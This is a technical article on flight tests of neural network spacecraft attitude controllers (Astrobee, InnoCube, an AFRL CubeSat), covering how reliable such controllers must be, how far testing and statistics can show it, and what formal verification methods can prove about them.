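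On 17 December the network made the same large turn six times in orbit. The satellite took between 44 and 96 seconds to settle within one degree, nearly twice as long on average as the 36 to 38 seconds it took in simulation. Once settled, it pointed about as accurately as in simulation. An extra half-minute hardly matters for a satellite with no deadline, but a lander that took twice as long as planned to turn upright would probably crash.

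### Against the ordinary controller

InnoCube's ordinary controller is a proportional-derivative controller. It commands a torque that grows with the pointing error and reduces that torque as the satellite turns faster, to avoid overshooting. In December 2025 the team ran both controllers through seven manoeuvres built around one repeated turn and six built around different turns. A manoeuvre succeeded if all three axes stayed within one degree of the target for at least 15 seconds.

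| | Learned controller | Ordinary controller |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with the repeated turn | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Successes with different turns | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Time to settle, when successful | 44 to 124 seconds | 66 to 134 seconds |
| Tolerance it could meet every time | 1 degree | 1.8 to 2 degrees |

The comparison favors the network because the two controllers had different accuracy goals. InnoCube's engineers had tuned the conventional controller by hand for a mission that needs to point only within 90 degrees for one task and 17 degrees for another, and they had not retuned it in orbit. The network was trained with rewards for getting within one degree. Djebko and colleagues present the figures as context, not as a test of which controller is better, and note that the conventional controller commanded the wheels more smoothly. To find out whether learning helps, someone would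 have to tune a conventional controller for the same one-degree goal and fly both.

The accuracy figures also depend on the gyroscopes alone. Gyroscopes measure how fast a satellite turns but not which way it faces, and InnoCube has no star tracker to measure its direction. Before most manoeuvres, the team assigned a value to the satellite's current orientation and had it turn relative to that value. They then used the same gyroscopes to measure how accurately it had turned. If the gyroscopes drifted, InnoCube could have turned away from its target while the data still showed an error of less than a degree.

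The operators limited each unsupervised experiment to 15 minutes. A separate monitor, which the team calls a safety cage, would have switched off the network if the satellite had turned faster than 20 degrees per second or broken other limits. InnoCube would then have drifted without control. It can tolerate this because it has solar panels on all its long sides and gains power even while tumbling. No experiment triggered the monitor, so its response to a real network failure remains untested in orbit.

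### AFRL's ladder of tests

Hobbs and colleagues describe how engineers tested AFRL's waypoint network in stages before it reached orbit, replacing the simulated parts with real ones a few at a time.

At the lowest level of fidelity, the team simulated everything using textbook equations of motion. Each run took little compute, so they could run thousands. Besides measuring typical performance, they searched for failures by trying combinations of conditions and by steering the simulation towards situations where the network was likely to do badly. They then repeated these tests at medium fidelity, with a model of the actual satellite.

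In the next stage, processor-in-the-loop testing, the team ran the network on the same type of processor as the satellite's and connected it to a simulator on another computer. Engineers have often tested flight processors by feeding them recorded data, which shows whether the software runs and how quickly. But recorded data stays the same however badly the network steers, while in a live simulator each command changes the next observation.

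The team ran ten of these tests and found two problems that appear only when the parts run together. The network was issuing waypoints too often, which left the satellite no time to settle between them, and the software was calculating the waypoint commands incorrectly. Ten tests are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

The third stage, hardware-in-the-loop testing, added a duplicate of the satellite's attitude-control board. The simulator still calculated the satellite's motion, because the team didn't measure the force that real wheels produced. The team ran eight tests and reported no specific errors from them. They didn't inject faults, such as a failing wheel or a bad sensor, although this kind of test rig allows it.

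Hobbs and colleagues include one more stage of testing, in which a robot physically imitates the spacecraft's motion, as Astrobee did on the granite table. They skipped it because the network did not process images or other raw sensor data. That was sensible in this case, but for a controller that steers by camera, this stage would have been the best chance to test it with real light, blur and noise before launch.

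In orbit, the CubeSat followed its target and then turned away when the Sun came too close, as intended. Its orientation stayed within about five degrees of the ground results most of the time. The largest differences appeared while it settled after a big turn, which is also when InnoCube differed most from its simulator. Five degrees is a small discrepancy for a sensor that may point up to 30 degrees away from its target, but an astronomical telescope would need a much closer match.

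This agreement is weaker evidence than a forecast would be, because the team produced the comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting state. Nobody can know that state precisely days in advance, so a ground test before launch can predict the general pattern and likely range of errors, but not the exact path.

In a statement of 28 July 2026, AFRL (2026) says that it sent the network up to a satellite already in orbit, and that the network controlled the satellite's orientation within a single orbit without human intervention. The flight also carried run-time assurance and a watchdog, a monitor that warns when a controller is likely to perform badly. The watchdog's prediction fell before the satellite left its target. AFRL presents both systems as a way to ensure the mission's safety, but they ran in shadow mode, recording what they would have done without acting, so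 neither could have stopped a bad command on this flight.

### Who was first?

Three of the four teams claim a first.

| Date | Machine | What the network produced | Claimed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2025 | Astrobee | First guesses for a solver | Control based on machine learning aboard the station |
| 27 May 2025 | Astrobee | Forces and torques | Reinforcement-learning control of a free-flying robot in space |
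| 30 October 2025 | InnoCube | Wheel torques | AI-based attitude control of a satellite in orbit |
| Announced 28 July 2026 | 6U CubeSat | Pointing waypoints | None |

The two Astrobee claims are compatible, since the first network only helped a solver and the second steered the robot itself. NRL's network turned Astrobee 20 degrees each way five months before Würzburg's flight. Djebko and colleagues write that AI-based attitude control had stayed in simulators and laboratories until the Würzburg flight. Their claim holds if a robot that flies through air inside a space station doesn't count as a spacecraft, which seems a reasonable distinction. AFRL doesn't claim to be first, and Hobbs and colleagues credit Würzburg with the earlier flight.

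Press reports dropped most of these qualifications. GovCIO Media's *NRL Demonstrates First Reinforcement Learning Robot Control in Space* left "free-flying" out of its headline. Semafor's *AI controls satellite in orbit for first time* (2025) described Würzburg's test as the first use of AI to control any satellite, although the Remote Agent, an older kind of AI, had run a space probe in 1999. Space.com's *Orbiting satellite uses AI to reorient itself* suggested that no satellite had controlled its own orientation before, but satellites have done so with conventional software for decades.

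### Conditions that these flights left out

NRL, Würzburg and AFRL have published results from a few hours of flight at most, which is too short for slow problems to develop. A steady outside push, such as the one from InnoCube's magnetism, makes the reaction wheels spin faster and faster until they reach their limit, so a working satellite has to slow them down regularly. The Würzburg team trained a second network to do this with the magnetic coils. A full test would take more than 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes), but a pass lasts about 12 minutes and the operators allowed only 15 minutes for unsupervised experiments, so that network has not yet been fully tested in orbit.

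None of the three teams deliberately disabled a wheel or a sensor in flight. The closest thing to such a failure was the sluggishness of InnoCube's wheels, which always recovered within seconds. None of the machines went through a critical event such as a landing, either. If the learned controller failed, InnoCube could drift and Astrobee could hover under its ordinary controller.

Neither satellite's network fired thrusters, which use up fuel and can change a satellite's orbit. In China, engineers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and Aerospace System Engineering Shanghai trained a network that sets the force of each thruster directly, with a second network to help keep the learned control stable. *Reinforcement Learning-based Attitude Control for Spacecraft with Reaction Jets* reports that the system completed large turns on a ground rig that combines real hardware with simulation,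 where a mistake cannot waste a satellite's fuel or send the satellite into the wrong orbit.

These results also provide little evidence about control under ice or in a radioactive cell, because disturbances in orbit are weak. InnoCube's wheels can push far harder than the magnetic forces that disturb it, whereas a slow underwater vehicle can meet a current as fast as itself. A robot arm in a radioactive cell has to grip and push things, and the contact force can change abruptly. Of the three closed-loop tests, only Astrobee's involved contact, which occurred during docking, and the network failed one of its two docking attempts.

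## How reliable must a controller be, and can tests show it?

How far a few hours of flight in orbit fall short as evidence depends on what a mission asks of its controller.

Suppose an operator wants a satellite to have a 95% chance of working for ten years. Wheels, batteries, radios and software can all end the mission early, so engineers divide the permitted 5% chance of failure among them and might allow the learned controller 1%. The controller then needs a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a failure. For the CubeSat, a failure would mean pointing its sensor at the Sun.

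### From ten years to one hour

Engineers usually turn such a requirement into an hourly rate by assuming that a failure is equally likely in every hour of the mission. If the rate is λ failures per hour, the chance of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt). Ten years is about 87,600 hours, so:

e^(−87,600λ) = 0.99

λ = −ln(0.99) ÷ 87,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The controller may fail no more than about 1.15 times in ten million hours, or once in roughly a thousand years. The average time between failures must be much longer than the ten-year mission, because a controller that failed once in ten years on average would have only a 37% chance of completing the mission without failing.

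A frozen network doesn't wear out or act at random, but it can still be given a failure rate, for the same reason conventional software can. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the randomness comes from the software's surroundings, which supply an unpredictable sequence of inputs. Some of those inputs may expose a flaw that was there from the start.

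Airliners have a much stricter target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a requirement cited in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The operator of a single uncrewed satellite can accept a failure rate more than a hundred times higher.

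### What a test without failures shows

Suppose engineers run the controller for T hours and it never fails. If its true rate were λ, the chance of such a clean run would be e^(−λT). They can claim 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than λ once that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05

T = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ ≈ 3.0 ÷ (1.15 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 26 million hours

One satellite would need almost 3,000 years to accumulate those hours, and a thousand satellites would need three. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 41 million hours. Engineers can also measure the testing in missions instead of hours. A controller that is exactly 99% reliable completes n missions without failure with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 299 missions.

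The 95% means that a controller worse than the target would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, it doesn't mean that the controller has a 95% chance of being good enough.

The calculation in hours assumes a constant failure rate, so a thousand new satellites flying for three years count the same as one flying for three thousand. That test would miss any problem that starts in the eighth year, such as a worn reaction wheel that the network can't handle. Counting complete missions avoids this assumption, because each one includes the late years when parts have worn.

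Both calculations assume that the tests are independent and represent real mission conditions. InnoCube's network succeeded in all 13 manoeuvres of its comparison with the ordinary controller. Thirteen independent successes would show, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 79%. But seven of the 13 repeated the same turn, so they are mostly evidence about that turn. On the second assumption, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) warn in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* that a network's accuracy on test data can inspire too much confidence, because relying on it means assuming that future data will resemble past data.

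When an assessor isn't sure that tests are independent, more failure-free results can eventually lower confidence in a controller. Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated the worst case for such an assessor in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. As failure-free results accumulated, the assessor's confidence rose at first and then fell towards zero. A very long run without failures may only mean that conditions stayed easy. A satellite repeating the same orbit through a quiet year meets nearly the same inputs thousands of times, so its operating hours are weaker evidence of reliability than their number suggests.

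### Why testing alone runs out

Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one in ten million hours, and our satellite's target rate is slightly above that. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years for the first failure.

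Testing a program and repairing each fault can take far too long to reach the one-in-a-billion target. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement in a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Repairing a program or retraining a network can also introduce new faults.

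Another possible way around the problem is to fly three different programs and let them vote. Suppose each gives a wrong answer once in a million times and they vote once a second. If their errors are independent, Butler and Finelli put the chance of a wrong majority at about one in a hundred million per hour. If the errors are not independent, that chance could be as high as 1%, and proving independence would take as much testing as proving the reliability of the whole system. In an experiment they describe, researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Three networks trained in the same simulator would share any gaps in that simulator, so there is little reason to expect them to fail together less often.

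Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They show that an observer with no prior opinion, who has seen a program run for t₀ hours without failing, should give it a t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t) chance of surviving another t hours. The odds are therefore even that it will run for as long again. To expect a 99% chance of success on the next mission, the observer would need to see 99 missions without failure. This is fewer than 299 because it predicts only the next mission, whereas 299 missions give 95% confidence in the controller's underlying reliability. It is still far more than any space programme could fly. A short test can support a stronger claim only if there were good reasons for confidence before it began.

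Ashmore (2014), however, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

### Evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a controller before testing it as a whole, because they have analysed the design and tested its parts. Ordinary Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results, but it requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly supply. In conservative Bayesian inference, the engineers state only how confident they are (θ) that the controller meets some design goal (ε). Many sets of probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leaves them least confident in the controller once the test results are included.

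For a test without failures, the formula from Zhao and colleagues becomes fairly simple. After n clean missions, the engineers' confidence that the chance of failure per mission is no worse than p, where p is larger than ε, is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This worst case assumes that a good controller only just meets its design goal and that a bad one only just misses the requirement, since a bad controller that comes so close is the hardest to detect. For our satellite, p is 0.01. Suppose the engineers designed for a failure chance a hundred times smaller, so ε is 0.0001. If they are 90% sure they achieved it, they need 76 missions without a failure to be 95% confident that the controller meets the requirement. If they are only 10% sure, they need 517.

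| Approach | Clean missions | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Classical test | 299 | 95% confidence in at least 99% reliability |
| Bayesian, no prior opinion | 99 | 99% chance that the next mission succeeds |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% sure beforehand | 76 | 95% confidence in at least 99% reliability |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% sure beforehand | 517 | 95% confidence in at least 99% reliability |

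Prior evidence can cut the testing by about three quarters, but the 76 ten-year missions still required are impossible to fly. The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the design goal, however long the test.

The result then depends on where the 90% came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, and on how often similar systems proved sound in service. Hardly any learned controllers have such a record. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses claiming very improbable accidents are often wrong, which is a reason to choose a modest θ. But Salako and Zhao (2022) find in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that testing is futile when prior confidence is too low, because even favourable results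 will eventually lower an assessor's confidence.

### Running the missions in a simulator

Testing for 26 million hours seems much more feasible in a simulator. At one command a second, the total is about 94 billion steps, and the last round of InnoCube's training alone took a billion. A team that has the resources to train such a network could probably simulate the 299 missions.

Butler and Finelli doubted that faster testing would help much, since real-time programs tend to use their computers' full capacity. But InnoCube's network needs only a small fraction of each second on its slow chip, so a laboratory computer can run it far faster than real time. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had eased the shortage of test hours. They also denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit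 on what tests can show. They think the doubt is now whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the rule that decides whether each result was correct.

For a spacecraft, the greatest doubt is whether the simulator is accurate. If engineers think there is a 5% chance that it omits something that would make the controller fail in flight, their estimate of the chance of failure can't fall below about 5%, however many missions they simulate. InnoCube's network happened to cope with its wheels' sluggishness, which the simulator had left out, but a gap in Schiaparelli's parachute model led to its crash.

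Importance sampling makes simulation more efficient by running dangerous cases more often than they would occur in practice and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a satellite starts with a fast tumble in one mission out of 10,000, and the controller fails in a tenth of those cases. The true failure rate is one in 100,000, so ordinary simulation would need about 100,000 runs to find one failure. If engineers start half of the runs with a fast tumble, they see a failure in about one run in 20. Fast tumbles are now 5,000 times too common, so the engineers count each failure as 1/5,000 of a failure to recover the correct rate.

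The correction works only if the engineers know how common a fast tumble is. If the real figure is one in 1,000, their estimate is ten times too optimistic, and more runs will only make the wrong estimate more precise. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need a validated simulation or an equally detailed source of information. The methods can also miss a failure that occurs in conditions the engineers didn't think to run more often.

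Adaptive stress testing uses a search algorithm to choose the test conditions. The algorithm adjusts disturbances such as sensor noise or a wheel that starts late, learns which ones bring the controller closer to failure, and favours combinations that are likely to occur in reality. Hobbs and colleagues recommend it for the early stage of testing, when simulations take few resources to run. It is good at finding faults that engineers can then fix. But it doesn't by itself estimate how often the controller will fail, and a search that finds no failures may have missed the conditions that cause them. It also can't find a failure that the simulator can't produce.

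### Estimating the reliability of one component

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, by Dong, Huang and colleagues in a team led from the University of Liverpool, presents a way to estimate how often a network will misclassify its inputs. The method divides the possible inputs into small regions. For each region, it estimates the probability that an input received in service will fall there and the share of inputs there that the network would misclassify. Multiplying the two figures for each region and adding up the results gives the probability of a mistake on a random input.

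Suppose an underwater vehicle uses a camera and a neural network to recognize its dock. The network errs on one in 1,000 images of clear water and one in 20 images of murky water. If 10% of the images are murky, the overall error rate is about 0.6%. If the vehicle moves to a bay where half the images are murky, the rate rises to about 2.6%, even though the network hasn't changed. The method therefore requires an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input will occur, but at an unexplored site this profile is partly a guess.

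The method also assumes that nearly identical inputs have the same correct answer. That is reasonable for recognizing a dock, but a controller's best command may change sharply between two similar positions, for example on either side of an obstacle. Dong and colleagues mainly assess classification, where each answer is right or wrong. To apply the method to a controller, engineers would need to define a mistake differently, since a slightly poor command often does no harm and the next one can correct it.

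The team demonstrated the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. They connected a component's error rate to the safety of the whole vehicle by identifying what could go wrong and tracing which combinations of faults would cause an accident. From this they calculated how many recognition errors the vehicle can tolerate. Because the underwater case was simulated, it shows that engineers can do the calculation, but not that the resulting figure would hold in the sea.

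### When each mission is the only one

A space agency may build one lander, fly it once and design the next one differently, so it can't collect millions of miles of data from identical vehicles as a car maker can. Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap" in which operators don't trust autonomous systems enough to allow the testing that would earn their trust.

The under-ice vehicle *Ran* had an unusually long record, with more than 40 missions before its loss. Even if the missions were independent and equally difficult, 40 successes would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of loss was below about 7% per mission. A vehicle with a 2% chance of loss per mission would more likely than not be lost within 40 missions.

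How much a team can rely on evidence from an earlier machine or place depends on how sure it is that the new one is no more dangerous. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver. If the company is 99% sure that a second city is no more dangerous, it needs about 19 million further miles there to make the same claim. If it is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the car drove in the first city. The same calculation applies to an updated version of the software. A controller moved from one satellite to another is likely to face larger differences than a car in a new city, and its engineers have far fewer hours from which to judge them.

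Where records are limited, engineers can ask experts to estimate the risk, as they did for Autosub3, the successor to the British vehicle lost under Antarctic ice in 2005. The experts considered faults from the vehicle's past missions and judged how likely each was to cause a loss in open water or under ice. Suppose a fault appears once in 20 missions and has a 1% chance of causing a loss in open water but a 40% chance under an ice shelf. It adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk of an open-water mission, but 2 points to the risk of one under the shelf. Engineers can thus learn from faults that did no harm at the time. However, this method can't account for a fault that has never appeared, and experts have much less experience of how neural networks fail than of how motors and batteries do.

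### Failures per hour and failures per demand

An hourly failure rate suits a controller that works continuously. For a system that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, Littlewood and Strigini recommend the probability of failure on demand. A landing is also best treated as a single demand. If it lasts six minutes and needs a 99% chance of success, the equivalent hourly rate is about one failure in ten hours. That is nearly a million times the rate allowed for our satellite, even though both have a 1% chance of failing in their mission. Engineers testing the landing controller should therefore count landings rather than hours. They need 299 landings without a failure, each with its own realistic wind, terrain and sensor errors.

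Engineers can also reduce the testing by adding a backup and measuring its reliability per demand. Suppose the satellite's learned controller makes a dangerous error once a year on average, and a simple backup misses one in 1,000 of these errors. Over ten years, the chance of a loss is about 10 × 0.001, or 1%, which meets the original requirement. To show each figure with 95% confidence, engineers need about three years of operation without a dangerous error and 2,995 successful demands on the backup. They could carry out both tests, but not 26 million hours of flight.

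The engineers should also record how a backup fails, because it can miss a real danger or step in when there is none. Salako and Muhammad studied these two types of failure in software that decides whether a self-driving car needs to intervene. If no failures have occurred, the distinction does not affect the assessor's confidence. After even one failure, an assessor who ignores its type may greatly underestimate how much more testing is needed. The type of failure is worth transmitting even over a slow link, since it takes only one bit.

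The calculation for the backup is valid only if the 2,995 demands resemble the situations in which the learned controller goes wrong. Thousands of tests with correct positions would not have revealed the weakness in DART's collision-avoidance software, which used the same false position as the navigation software.

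## What can be proved about a neural network controller?

Tests cover only a sample of the situations a controller might meet, while a proof can cover every situation in a stated range, including combinations nobody thought to test. A proof also needs no record of failure-free missions. That makes proof attractive for a machine that will fly only once. But a proof applies to a mathematical description of the network and the machine, and somebody still has to show that the description is accurate.

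Engineers could try to prove two different things about the CubeSat. The first is that, for every observation in a given range, the network produces a waypoint at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The second is that the sensor never comes within 45 degrees of the Sun as the satellite moves. The first doesn't guarantee the second. If two safe waypoints lie on opposite sides of the Sun, the satellite may sweep its sensor across the Sun while turning from one to the other. The operator needs the proof about motion, which is much harder because it depends on a long sequence of commands and on how the satellite responds to each.

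### Bounding a network's output

A proof about the network alone shows that if the input x satisfies condition P, then the output N(x) satisfies condition Q. Verification software usually searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. The software proves the property if it shows that no counterexample exists. If it finds one, engineers can examine that case.

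Even a narrow range contains far too many inputs to try one by one, so the software calculates with whole ranges instead. Many networks use units that pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero, written max(0, z). A tiny network might add the outputs of two such units:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

If x lies between −1 and 1, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so simple interval arithmetic puts y between 0 and 2. But y never exceeds 1, because whenever one unit's output is positive, the other's is zero. The simple bounds are valid but loose because they are calculated as if the units were independent, when both depend on the same x.

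Splitting the range at zero fixes this. For x between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0, so y lies between 0 and 1. For x between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0, and y again lies between 0 and 1. Together the two halves give the true range, 0 to 1. If the requirement were that y stay below 1.5, the split bounds would prove it, while the simple bounds would not.

Branch-and-bound verification repeats this procedure on a large scale. The software computes bounds for the whole input range and stops if they satisfy the requirement. Otherwise it tries some inputs to look for a counterexample, splits the problem into pieces and computes new bounds for each. It then keeps splitting the pieces it has not yet proved. In the worst case each unit doubles the number of pieces, so a network with 300 units could produce about 10⁹⁰ pieces.

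Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. Between −1 and 1, the line (x + 1)/2 never falls below max(0, x), and the line (1 − x)/2 never falls below max(0, −x). Adding the two lines cancels x and gives an upper bound of 1 for the sum of the two functions. This is the sum's true maximum, so no splitting is needed. The leading tools combine such bounds with branch and bound, and process many pieces at once on graphics processors.

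### From days to two minutes

The best-known early test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid another. Each has 300 units and takes five numbers describing the positions and motion of the two aircraft. Researchers wrote ten properties that the advice should satisfy and checked them with the program Reluplex. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

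In the 2026 competition, three tools each solved all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement, but better bounds matter too, because a faster computer alone could check only a tiny fraction of 10⁹⁰ pieces.

The competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. A year later there were 11 teams and 30 sets. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or about 94%. The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, more than ten thousand times the number of connections in InnoCube's controller.

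A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, though. The winner solved only 38 of 60 deliberately hard problems about seven-layer image classifiers. Difficulty also depends on the width of the input range and how engineers trained the network. A controller's proof has to cover every state the machine might be in, whereas a proof that one photograph keeps its label when each pixel changes slightly covers a tiny part of what a camera might see.

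### Following the machine through time

ACAS Xu's original properties concern single pieces of advice. In a related problem, VerticalCAS, the task is to determine whether two aircraft stay apart when one of them follows a network's advice second after second. VerticalCAS belongs to a separate competition for control loops, which Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*.

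Most tools in that competition use closed-loop reachability. They start with a set of possible states and compute a set that contains every command the network could output in those states. They then apply the equations of motion to get a set that contains every possible next state, and repeat. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the machine can't enter it during the period covered. If one touches it, the danger may be real, or the set may include states the machine can't reach.

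The sets tend to grow because each calculation rounds outward and the next one starts from that overestimate. Suppose a machine is somewhere between −1 and 1 metre from its target, and at every step the controller moves it halfway there. After ten steps it's within a millimetre. But software that treats the position and the command as independent will combine a position of 1 metre with the command meant for −1 metre, and calculate that the machine could be 1.5 metres away. The computed range grows by half at every step, and after ten steps it extends about 58 metres on either side of the target.

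This is the same mistake as in the tiny network, where the simple bounds did not account for both units depending on x. Reachability tools avoid much of it by writing later states as formulas in the starting state, with a small allowance for error. They can also split the starting set, but the computation required rises steeply with the number of state variables, the numbers needed to describe the machine's condition. Cutting each variable's range into ten parts gives 10,000 pieces for four variables and a trillion for 12.

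The 2026 control-loop competition tested four tools on the same 12 problems as in 2025. In one problem, a car's cruise controller has to keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead starts to slow down. Its network has five layers of 20 units, and each car's starting speed varies by less than 1%. In another, a simple vehicle has ten seconds to reach its goal from a starting square whose sides are about 0.5% of the distance to the goal. Both problems involve about 50 commands. InnoCube needed 44 to 124 commands to settle after a turn, which is fairly close, but a ten-year mission at one command a second would involve more than 300 million.

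### A quantity that falls at every step

Engineers can avoid following the machine through time if they find a suitable function of its state. A Lyapunov function V works like a measure of remaining energy. If x is the current state and x′ is the state one step later under the network's command, V has to satisfy three conditions:

- V(x) = 0 at the target
- V(x) > 0 everywhere else
- V(x′) < V(x) everywhere except at the target

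Under suitable mathematical conditions, a machine whose energy keeps falling in this way settles at the target. A barrier certificate B deals with safety instead. It uses a threshold β to separate the states that the machine can reach from those it must avoid:

- B(x) ≤ β for every starting state
- B(x) > β for every unsafe state
- if B(x) ≤ β, then B(x′) ≤ β

The machine starts on the safe side of the threshold and no step can take it across, so it never becomes unsafe. Engineers can also use barrier functions to filter a controller's commands during operation, but here the function is part of a proof completed beforehand.

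Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine the two ideas to show that a machine reaches its goal and avoids danger on the way. Their function V needs two thresholds, with α greater than β, and a minimum drop ε greater than zero:

- V(x) ≤ β for every starting state
- V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state
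- V(x) − V(x′) ≥ ε for every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ β

The machine that moves halfway to its target at each step shows how this works. Suppose it starts within 1 metre of the target, its goal is to get within 0.1 metres, and anything 2 metres or more away is unsafe. Let V(x) = x². Then V is at most 1 in starting states and at least 4 in unsafe ones. Each step cuts V by three quarters, which outside the goal is a drop of more than 0.0075. Since V starts at 1 or less and can't fall below zero, the machine must reach its goal within 133 steps. It needs at most four, so the bound is valid but very loose.

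Errors don't build up, because the conditions involve only one step at a time. But the conditions have to hold for every relevant state, and someone has to find V. For a neural controller, researchers often train a second network to serve as V and then check it with verification software. In the 2026 competition for single networks, one set contained 12 such problems, for machines with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

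### A proof for docking

Mandal and colleagues applied their method to a simulated 12-kilogram spacecraft approaching another spacecraft in two dimensions. Its state is described by two position variables and two velocity variables. The controller can apply up to one newton of thrust in each direction and has to steer the spacecraft into a small square around the other one. It must also keep the spacecraft under a speed limit that falls from about 0.22 metres per second at a distance of ten metres to 0.2 at the centre.

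Ordinary reinforcement learning produced controllers that docked reliably but often broke the speed limit. One controller with two layers of 32 units docked in all 4,000 simulated runs but kept to the limit in only 5%. Docking took at least 50 steps on average, and a direct proof would have needed a copy of the network for each step. The researchers judged this too much for even the best verification software.

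They settled on a controller with two layers of 20 units and a certificate network with two layers of 30. They trained the two together, then had verification software search for states that violated the conditions. Whenever it found one, they added nearby states to the training data and trained again, until the software showed that no violations remained. They also fixed the certificate's value in advance for goal states and unsafe states, which left less for the network to learn.

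Without that last step, the method worked once in 25 attempts. With it, the researchers obtained proofs for starting positions up to three metres from the centre along each axis, but attempts at four and five metres failed within the 12-hour limit. They extended the range by chaining proofs together. The first controller handled the area near the goal, the second brought the spacecraft into the first one's area, and so on. With five stages, they covered starting positions up to 11 metres along each axis in just over 5.7 hours of computing.

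The proof is about a controller that the team trained for the purpose, made of five networks and a rule for switching between them. An operator who already has a trained network can't expect to prove the same thing about it without changing it.

### Are these methods still impractical for spacecraft?

Hobbs and colleagues write that formal verification remains limited to small state spaces and short time horizons, which makes it impractical for complex spacecraft control. The problems described so far give some idea of the scale:

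| Problem | Inputs or state variables | Network | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 5 inputs | 300 units | One output |
| Largest image classifier | Up to 150,528 inputs | 138 million parameters | One output |
| Cruise control | 6 state variables | 5 layers of 20 units | 5 seconds |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 state variables | 2 layers of 20 units per stage | Unlimited |

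Reachability analysis covers only short horizons, but a certificate has no time limit. Mandal and colleagues produced one for docking in 2024.

The objection about small state spaces still holds. Docking in three dimensions while controlling orientation takes at least 12 state variables, not four, and fuel, flexible solar panels or wheel speeds would add more. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) still uses the same four variables for its docking study, with a conventional controller and a network that only adds a correction. The network is also part of the difficulty. Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, obtained machine-checked proofs for docking and for attitude control in three dimensions by using explicit formulas instead of networks.

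Engineers therefore still can't fully prove how a complex spacecraft will move under a network's control, but narrower proofs may be practical now. For the CubeSat, they could try to prove that no waypoint lies too close to the Sun. For InnoCube, they could try to prove that the network always commands a torque that slows the satellite when it's turning too fast. Each property concerns a single output, and the networks are small by the standards of the competition. A tool might not be able to cover the full range of InnoCube's 39 inputs, but trying would cost far less than a flight, and a counterexample would be useful in itself.

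### What a valid proof leaves open

A correct proof may not establish the property an operator needs. One of Mandal and colleagues' smallest networks never broke the speed limit in simulation, but it docked in only 10% of runs. It would have passed if only safety had to be proved. Their combined certificate rules this out because it also requires the spacecraft to arrive, but it sets no useful deadline. It guarantees only that V falls by 10⁻⁷ at each step, so a fall from 1 to 0 could take ten million steps, or nearly four months at one step a second. The controller would almost certainly dock much sooner, but an operator with limited fuel would need a separate proof of that.

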